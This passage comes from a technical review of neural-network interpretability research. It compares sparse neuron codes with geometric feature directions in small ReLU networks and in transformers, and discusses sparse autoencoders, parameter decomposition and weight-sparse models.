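To test how much of the network these descriptions explain, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim built a simpler one. They kept the trained codes but set every input weight within a code to one value and every other input weight to a second. For the output weights, they used the pseudoinverse multiplied by a third number. With the best choice of these three numbers, the simpler network's loss was 1.13 times the trained network's.

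They then replaced the trained codes with designed ones. Some were random, and others used every neuron equally often. To reduce the overlaps, they repeatedly swapped a neuron in one code with a neuron in another, and kept the swap if it did not increase the sum of the squared overlaps.

| Codes used with three numbers | Loss relative to the trained network |
|---|---|
| Trained codes | 1.13 |
| Random | 1.90 |
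| Neurons used equally | 1.67 |
| Random, overlaps reduced | 1.36 |
| Neurons used equally, overlaps reduced | 1.12 |

The designed codes in the table all have five neurons per feature. When 100 such codes use 50 neurons equally, two codes share 0.45 neurons on average, however the codes are arranged. Among random five-neuron codes, about 7% of pairs share two or more neurons. The exchanges can't change the average overlap, so the drop from 1.67 to 1.12 must come from more even overlaps. This makes sense because a fourth-power loss penalizes the largest interference most.

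A designed set of codes worked marginally better than the trained set in the three-number network, so these particular codes were not essential. The codes need a suitable size and small, even overlaps. Cosines describe the same overlaps geometrically, since reducing the squared overlaps between codes of equal size also reduces their squared cosines.

Each description therefore adds something the other lacks. The codes show which neurons carry a feature and how the ReLU separates them from the rest. The geometry gives the readout and explains why the outputs are shrunken and why many different sets of codes would work about equally well.

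### What remains unexplained

None of the simplified networks matched the trained one, and both the input and output weights contribute to the difference. Letting every input weight vary, while keeping the trained codes and the pseudoinverse, lowered the loss from 1.13 to 1.05 times that of the trained network. Keeping the two input values but training the output weights freely lowered it from 1.13 to 1.06 times.

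Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim partly explained why the input weights are uneven. Neurons that belong to more codes have smaller weights, with a correlation of −0.82, as one would expect if training reduced the influence of overloaded neurons. This accounts for about 67% of the variation. But when they fitted individual weights to a designed code in which every neuron belonged to the same number of codes, the weights varied almost as much as in the trained network, so something else must also affect them. The small differences between the output weights and the pseudoinverse are also unexplained.

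They also trained a network with 500 neurons and 1,000 features. Its error was again spread evenly across the features, but they did not check whether it had codes.

### Where else sparse codes appear

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim compare their results with a network that Gibson described in 2026. Gibson's network also has one layer of ReLU neurons and receives sparse inputs of varying size, but its output only has to indicate which inputs are active. The correct output for an active input is the same fixed value, however large the input is. Training again produced binary codes.

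Gibson's title, *Neural networks learn bloom filters*, refers to a method of storing a set in a row of bits. Each member switches on several bits, and an item counts as present if all its bits are on. As in the 50-neuron network, the weights within a code are unequal, the output weights differ from a scaled pseudoinverse, and the trained network performs better than designed ones. Finding the same solution in two tasks makes it less likely that the codes are an accident of one set-up.

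Borobia and colleagues compared losses across a wider set of 400 small networks, which had 50 to 400 neurons and two or four times as many features as neurons. Some were untrained controls with random directions. As with the published matrices, they calculated how many features can be active before a weighted sum and a cut-off can no longer always detect the worst-placed one, but here they used the neurons' totals before the ReLU. A limit of 4.5 allows up to four active features. With two features per neuron, the averages were as follows.

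| Neurons | Trained on fourth power | Trained on square | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.5 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 6.0 | 1.0 | 4.4 |
| 200 | 8.0 | 1.0 | 6.2 |
| 400 | 10.5 | 1.1 | 8.9 |

The difference between the two losses is large at every width, which supports the explanation based on large errors. The advantage over random directions is smaller and falls from 42% at 50 neurons to 18% at 400. Borobia and colleagues used the same number of training steps at every width, so the largest networks may have needed more training.

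They also found that in the 50-neuron networks trained on squared error, the ReLU changed only 4.6% of the totals it received, and concluded that these networks are effectively linear. But their test inputs were all 0 or 1. A neuron that serves a single feature never receives a negative total from such inputs, so its ReLU changes nothing. A network that computes half of the functions with one neuron each would also look linear in this test, even though it computes those functions correctly when inputs are negative.

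These measurements concern directions, so they don't show whether the wider networks have sparse codes. Geometry alone couldn't settle this either, because random directions, which involve every neuron, also come close to the interference floor. But in Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's task, a random network had about 56 times the trained network's loss. That is twice the loss from ignoring half of the functions, so the random network did no better than one that always outputs zero.

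The ReLU probably explains much of this contrast. A random direction has negative weights into about half the neurons, and the ReLU removes that part of the signal when the input is positive. A sparse code carries nearly all the signal on positive weights, so the ReLU removes little of it. In a sample of features from 50-neuron networks, Borobia and colleagues estimated that the ReLU lowered the detection limit by about 0.9 after training on the fourth power and by about 2.0 for random directions. The arrangement of directions before the ReLU is therefore not enough to predict how well a network computes.

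Networks with too few neurons don't always learn sparse codes. In Newgas's *Compressed Computation*, networks trained to compute the AND of every pair of inputs learned dense circuits, unlike the sparse constructions that theorists had proposed for this task. Listing a few neurons for each feature would describe such circuits poorly.

The choice of error measure also matters in theory for this task. *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows that making the expected number of wrong ANDs approach zero can take twice as many dimensions as making all of them correct with high probability, because errors tend to occur together.

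The dense result matters for the code view because computing an AND requires combining inputs, which the 50-neuron network never has to do. Training networks on the all-pairs task with several loss exponents would show whether the loss or the task makes the solution dense.

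## From small networks to language models

Language models are transformers, and only part of a transformer consists of neurons like those Adler and colleagues studied. Each hidden neuron in an MLP applies a nonlinear function to the weighted sum of its inputs, but the transformer applies no such function to the individual coordinates of the residual stream, the vector that connects the layers. Whether a code or a direction better describes a feature therefore depends on where the feature is in the transformer.

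### Where coordinates matter

Suppose one part of a network writes feature F along (1, 0) and feature G along (0, 1), and the next part reads G with the weights (0, 1). Rotating the whole space by 45 degrees changes every nonzero vector in it, but if those weights rotate too, every score stays the same. If a ReLU acts on each coordinate before the weights are applied, the rotation can change the scores. The table shows both cases when G has strength 2 and F is absent.

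| | Original | Rotated by 45° |
|---|---|---|
| Activation vector | (0, 2) | (−1.41, 1.41) |
| Reader's weights | (0, 1) | (−0.71, 0.71) |
| Score | 2 | 2 |
| Vector after a ReLU | (0, 2) | (0, 1.41) |
| Score after a ReLU | 2 | 1 |

Choosing new weights for the reader doesn't fix the problem. Only the weights (−1.41, 1.41) give G the right score whenever F or G is present alone. When both have strength 1, the rotated vector is (0, 1.41), and these weights give G a score of 2 instead of 1.

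The residual stream resembles the case without the ReLU. Before the rotation, a list of the signs of G's weights would contain one plus, for the second coordinate. Afterwards it would also contain a minus for the first. The network behaves the same either way, so a code over the residual stream's coordinates is arbitrary. The rotation also changes the directions of F and G, but they stay perpendicular.

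Angles in the residual stream are meaningful partly because of normalization. Elhage and colleagues' observation about word vectors allowed any invertible linear map, which can change angles. But most transformers divide the residual stream vector by its size before each layer processes it. The only maps that commute with this step are rotations, reflections and uniform scaling, which all preserve angles.

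In a hidden layer of ReLU neurons, by contrast, the signs are better defined than the angles. Doubling all the weights and the bias going into one neuron and halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's output unchanged. In the three-neuron layer from the start, doing this to neuron B changes the two feature directions from (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1) to (1, 2, 0) and (0, 2, 1). The cosine between them rises from 0.5 to 0.8, but the codes are still {A, B} and {B, C}.

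*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) seems to contradict the argument about the residual stream, because it reads features from the signs of a transformer's raw coordinates. In a copy of the 2022 toy network, matching signs detected 88–100% of the represented features and worked as well as projecting onto each feature's direction. *Bag of Dims*, apparently another version of the same work, reports that flipping a feature's sign pattern suppressed its concept in four language models.

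These are signs of activations, not weights, and reading them doesn't require special coordinates. After a random rotation, two vectors at an angle of θ degrees have opposite signs on θ/180 of their coordinates on average. Perpendicular vectors therefore match on about half of their signs, and vectors 60 degrees apart match on about two thirds. With 4,096 coordinates, chance typically shifts these fractions by less than one percentage point, so counting matching signs estimates an angle well in almost any basis. Evidence that the original coordinates are special would have to show that sign matching works worse after a random rotation. The original coordinates could be somewhat special because common optimizers such as Adam scale the update to each weight separately, so training may favour some coordinates even when the network's function doesn't.

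### No direct test so far

As of late 2026, no one seems to have published a test of feature channel coding in a transformer. Adler and colleagues found codes in MLPs that had learned Boolean functions and left production networks to future work. In their abstract, they claim only that the theory "potentially underlies" other kinds of computation.

In their survey, Shi and colleagues describe experiments from 2023 in which Gurnee and colleagues tried to detect properties of text using as few neurons as possible in the Pythia models. In early layers, single neurons that responded to a compound word also responded to unrelated phrases. The summed activations of three neurons separated one compound almost perfectly from the other word combinations in the data.

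Those three neurons look like a code for "this word followed by that one". But the researchers found them by their activations, and feature channel coding is a claim about weights. It predicts that the directions for both words, including the one that attention copies from the earlier token, have positive weights into the same neurons. This would be fairly easy to test because the neurons are already identified.

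The same experiments found a neuron that detects French. Removing it raised the loss by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters and by 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion. Larger codes would explain the difference, because each neuron would matter less, but so would any other kind of redundancy. Plausible labels for neurons are weak evidence too. Shi and colleagues cite work by Bolukbasi and colleagues in which the examples that most activated a random direction formed a coherent set about as often as those for a trained neuron.

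*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) gives a better reason to treat neurons as units. It finds that gated neurons, which are common in recent models, are sparsely active, and the most active ones carry much of the relevant information about a token. Its subtitle calls many transcoder features "neurons in disguise".

It also looked for neurons of one network inside a second network trained to imitate it. Where the second network had a matching neuron, it reproduced the original's behaviour with a median R² of 0.858. For some neurons without a match, the information was still present along an output direction, with an R² of 0.622. One network can therefore use several neurons to do what another does with one. Both views predict this, so the result doesn't favour either.

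Another test concerns computation in superposition, which both views assume. A network that computes this way has to remove interference while preserving the features, so it should treat changes along feature directions differently from changes along other directions. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, looked for this difference by perturbing activations in the residual stream. They found that the activations were robust to small perturbations, and they present their results as evidence for feature-specific error correction. According to their post about the work, *Evidence for feature specific error correction in LLMs*, earlier evidence that language models compute in superposition was only theoretical. The test supports the existence of special directions but does not address whether sets of neurons implement them.

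### Attention, gates and graded features

Attention has no neurons in the usual sense. A head scores an earlier token by taking the dot product of two vectors, and applying the same rotation to both does not change the score, so their coordinates are arbitrary. The coordinates of the information the head copies are also arbitrary, because that information passes through two linear maps in a row. Each head has its own softmax, so whole heads are distinct units, and one could define a code as a set of heads. For the heads that count characters in Claude 3.5 Haiku, such a code would omit the offsets that make their outputs add up to a useful curve.

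Gated neurons cause a different problem. Each has two sets of incoming weights and computes two weighted sums. It passes one sum through a smooth function similar to ReLU and multiplies the result by the other. With a ReLU for simplicity, a neuron that receives x in one sum and y in the other computes

ReLU(x)·y.

For inputs of 0 and 1, this computes AND exactly without any bias. But x has a weight only in the first sum and y only in the second, so the two inputs don't have the matching columns that the code-based methods look for.

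The distinction between positive and negative witnesses is also no longer well defined, because reversing the signs of all the second sum's weights and all the outgoing weights leaves the output unchanged. A sign-based method could avoid this by using the products of the two sets of signs, which stay the same. Gates are therefore a technical obstacle, in that someone would have to define codes for them, but nothing rules such codes out.

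Graded features may be a deeper obstacle. The soft AND ReLU(x + y − 1) gives 1 when both inputs are 1, but it also gives 1 when x is 2 and y is 0. So when inputs vary in strength, a set of active neurons doesn't establish that both inputs are present. The network with 50 neurons and 100 functions showed that codes can carry graded values, but each of its functions had only one input. When the answer depends on the relative sizes of many activations, as in addition on a circle, the set of active neurons isn't enough to identify it.

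### Features of the data or features of the model

Directions are well defined in the residual stream, but the directions that researchers find there may not be the ones the network uses. In *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* (2025), researchers at Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, argued that analysing each layer's activations in isolation is likely to produce "features of the activations" instead of features of the model, which are the ones its own computations use.

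The data can cause this mismatch. In one example, a network computes something from two inputs, x and y, which always lie on a complicated curve in the data. The network treats the inputs as independent, so its computation doesn't depend on the curve. The curve still appears in the activations, and a researcher might mistake it for something the network had learned.

A network's own calculations can also leave misleading patterns in its activations. The Apollo researchers describe a layer that approximates x² with ten neurons, where the next layer uses only one direction in the ten-dimensional space. The same problem arises with two neurons that compute ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), which sum to |x|. Every activation vector lies on one of the two axes, so a sparse autoencoder would probably learn the directions (1, 0), for "x is positive", and (0, 1), for "x is negative". But if the next layer depends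 only on the sum, it uses the direction (1, 1), which can be read directly from the outgoing weights even though no activation vector points along it.

Sparsity can also mislead. The Apollo researchers argued that the sparsest description of a layer need not be the one the network uses. Suppose a layer represents red and blue squares and circles, and later layers read colour and shape separately. A sparse autoencoder with four entries can represent each object with one active entry, such as "red square". Separate entries for colour and shape would require two active entries per object, so training favours the combinations. The researchers acknowledged in the comments that sparsity doesn't always favour combinations. For example, if three features from one family and three from another are active together, separate entries require six active entries and combinations require nine.

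Shi and colleagues describe a 2024 case study by Braun and colleagues that supports the argument. An ordinary sparse autoencoder assigned 593 entries to a cluster around one direction along which the activations varied widely, while an autoencoder trained to preserve the model's output and later activations assigned two. Replacing the values along that direction after the first token barely changed the output, so most of the 593 entries described variation that the model hardly used.

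In replies to the post, readers suggested intervening on a feature to test whether the model uses it. The Apollo researchers answered that this shows whether a direction has an effect, but doesn't distinguish the true feature from one with a similar direction. Another reader argued that finding "red square" when the model represents red and square separately isn't necessarily a problem, because analysing a calculation at different levels of abstraction is useful. The researchers replied that the same defence would apply to raw neurons, which describe the activations without any error. Every feature is some linear combination of neurons, they said, and the hard part is finding out which combinations the model uses. The reader answered that people can understand "red square" but find it much harder to recognize concepts in raw neuron activations.

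The researchers' reply is convincing if the aim is to explain a calculation. It is less convincing for monitoring, where reliably detecting a concept may be enough. However, the post warns that features without a clean causal role could also mislead monitors.

One commenter pointed out that gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes in the activations, recover the right direction in the x² example. They also do so in the two-neuron example, where the gradient of the sum is (1, 1) for every nonzero input. The argument is therefore about the evidence researchers use, and it doesn't show that directions are the wrong description. The post also applies the argument to methods that look at individual neurons' activations. Most of it doesn't apply to the study of line breaks, because Gurnee and colleagues traced how attention heads used the curve and then intervened on it.

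Weights have the opposite weakness, since they don't show what a network's inputs and outputs represent. Another commenter wrote that no matter how well someone knows the weights of a classifier that separates A from B, they can't judge its safety without knowing what A and B are. Similarly, the code for "x3 and x11" shows that the network combines two inputs, but we need data to learn what those inputs mean.

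### Splitting the weights into parts

The post suggested dividing the weights into circuits without first decomposing the activations. Connecting directions through the weights is unreliable because the weight between two overlapping features includes contributions from other features. Shi and colleagues describe a report by Olah and colleagues in which such contributions were as large as some real connections, so a threshold on size couldn't separate them. Olah and colleagues label this report low-confidence.

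Attribution-based parameter decomposition, which Braun and colleagues introduced in 2025, splits a network's weights into components. The components must add up to the original weights, each should be simple (of low rank), and only a few should be needed for any one input. According to Shi and colleagues, the method recovered the known mechanisms of several toy networks, including some with features in superposition and some with mechanisms spread across layers.

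The method is expensive because every component contains a full-sized copy of every weight matrix. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) replaces these components with much smaller pieces called subcomponents. It approximates each weight matrix as

W ≈ U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + U₃V₃ᵀ + …

The vector V determines what a subcomponent reads from the layer's input, and U determines where it writes the result. The method learns which subcomponents matter on each input and trains with random masks that weaken the others.

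The weight matrix of the three-neuron layer splits exactly into two subcomponents. One reads x1 + x2, with V = (1, 1, 0, 0), and writes to A and B, with U = (1, 1, 0). The other reads x3 + x4 and writes to B and C. The two U vectors are the codes {A, B} and {B, C}.

This is the factorization W = CD that Adler and colleagues proposed, with the vectors U as the columns of C and the vectors V as the rows of D. They had difficulty because many factorizations give the same W. For example, one subcomponent could read half the sum of all four inputs and write along (1, 2, 1), while another reads half of x1 + x2 − x3 − x4 and writes along (1, 0, −1). These two subcomponents also add up to the original matrix. Parameter decomposition selects between such alternatives by counting how many subcomponents each input requires.

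| True inputs | Split by code | Alternative split |
|---|---|---|
| x1 and x2 | 1 | 2 |
| x3 and x4 | 1 | 2 |
| x1 and x3 | 2 | 1 |
| all four | 2 | 1 |

The method favors the split by code if the layer mostly receives one complete feature at a time. If all six pairs of inputs are equally common, it favors the alternative, which uses an average of 1.33 subcomponents, compared with 1.67 for the split by code. The data therefore affect the result even though the method decomposes weights. Its advantage over a sparse autoencoder is that its parts must reproduce the network's actual weights and outputs, so nothing requires a separate part for a pattern in the data that no computation uses.

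The method also preserves the interference at neuron B. When x1 and x3 are true, each subcomponent adds 1 to B's input. B's bias of −1 then leaves an activation of 1, as in the original layer. The transcoder in the earlier example lost this activation.

Each subcomponent of an MLP's input matrix consists of a direction in the residual stream, V, and a vector U that assigns a weight to every neuron. V is geometric, while U resembles a code. In the output matrix, the roles of V and U are reversed. In attention matrices, individual coordinates aren't meaningful on either side, so only the geometric description applies. Even in MLPs, the neuron weights form a code only if most of them are close to zero, which the method doesn't require.

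In *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, Christensen and Smith (2025) adapted the method to transformers. They recovered the expected two-step circuit in a toy model built to continue repeated sequences. In GPT-2 small, they found subcomponents for concepts such as "golf" and "basketball".

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) goes further by decomposing all 24 weight matrices in the layers of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. These include the matrices for attention, which attribution graphs originally took as given. The decomposition allowed up to 38,912 subcomponents, of which about 10,000 were ever measurably important. An average token position used 205 of those, or about 2%.

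These counts show that a few parts of the weights are enough at each position, but not that people can understand those parts. The model is also small, and Shi and colleagues note that demonstrations of parameter decomposition remain smaller than those of sparse autoencoders. A mechanism that spans several matrices appears as several subcomponents, and grouping them is still an open task. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* grouped them by hand in its toy networks, where the right groups were known, and left an automatic method to future work.

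### Training with few weights

Researchers can train a network to have very few nonzero weights from the start, instead of splitting the weights of a finished network. In 2025, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers in which most weights are zero. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists this approach among methods that make networks interpretable by design.

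Limiting the number of nonzero weights gives the residual stream preferred coordinates, because the number of nonzero weights a neuron needs depends on the coordinates. A neuron with the weights (1, 0) depends on one coordinate of its input. Rotating the coordinates by 45 degrees changes its weights to (0.71, 0.71), so it needs two nonzero weights to compute the same output. It therefore makes sense to ask which coordinates a feature uses.

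*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends this to single weights. It examines a circuit from Gao and colleagues that closes quoted strings. One neuron in the first MLP has 86 nonzero incoming weights, each from one coordinate of the residual stream. The paper assigns a weight a written condition, such as "inside double-quoted span", and scores how well the condition fits. The score is the smaller of a recovery value and one minus an inverse value, so it is high only if recovery is near 1 and the inverse is near 0. A high score presumably means that the weight matters where the condition holds and not elsewhere.

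Several of this neuron's weights score 0.99 or 1.00, but another scores 0.00. At least one weight with a perfect score has an effect on the model's error no larger than noise, so a clear description doesn't prove that a weight is important. The example also shows that even a sparse network can have neurons with dozens of inputs.

This is the closest that work on transformers has come to the code view, because the pattern of zero and nonzero weights shows which units are connected. But it doesn't test whether all the inputs to a feature go to the same set of neurons. It also can't explain an existing model, since the sparse model is a different network. Feature channel coding, by contrast, was meant to describe what ordinary training produces.

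### Superposition and sparse coding

Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes*, combine several theories in three steps. The first uses identifiability theory, which studies when learning must recover the factors that produced the data. According to this theory, networks trained to classify recover these factors up to a linear mixture. The second step uses compressed sensing to separate the mixture by searching for a sparse set of feature values. The third uses behavioural tasks to test whether the resulting features match concepts that people understand.

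The second step works because the features are sparse. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (Liu, Issa and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that Klindt co-authored, gives the usual condition. If there are n features and at most k are active at once, a random mixture needs a number of dimensions proportional to k·ln(n/k). With 10,000 features and ten active, the number of dimensions needed is about 69 times a constant.

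Shi and colleagues point out that the theorem behind the first step assumes as many dimensions as underlying factors, while superposition involves fewer dimensions. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that a network with more features than dimensions produces the linear mixture the second step needs.

The "codes" in the title are lists of feature values, as in sparse coding, so the framework doesn't connect the geometric view to the code view. It doesn't need to specify which neurons a feature uses, because rotating all the activations would also rotate the directions in the mixture, and the same sparse feature values would still explain every vector.

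Liu and colleagues show that standard measures of similarity between two networks depend on both the features and the dot products between the features' directions. If two networks represent the same 1,000 features along unrelated random directions in 100 dimensions, their predicted similarity is only about 0.09, although both contain the same information. Comparing the recovered features instead of the raw activations restores most of the similarity.

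Klindt and colleagues' framework could still give the code view something it lacks, a way to recover features from a mixture. Adler and colleagues need the matrix D, which separates mixed inputs into features, to find codes in a deep layer. But the three steps in Klindt and colleagues' framework cover only how networks represent features and how researchers can recover them. They don't explain how an MLP combines two recovered features into a new one, which depends on the matrix C and the biases.
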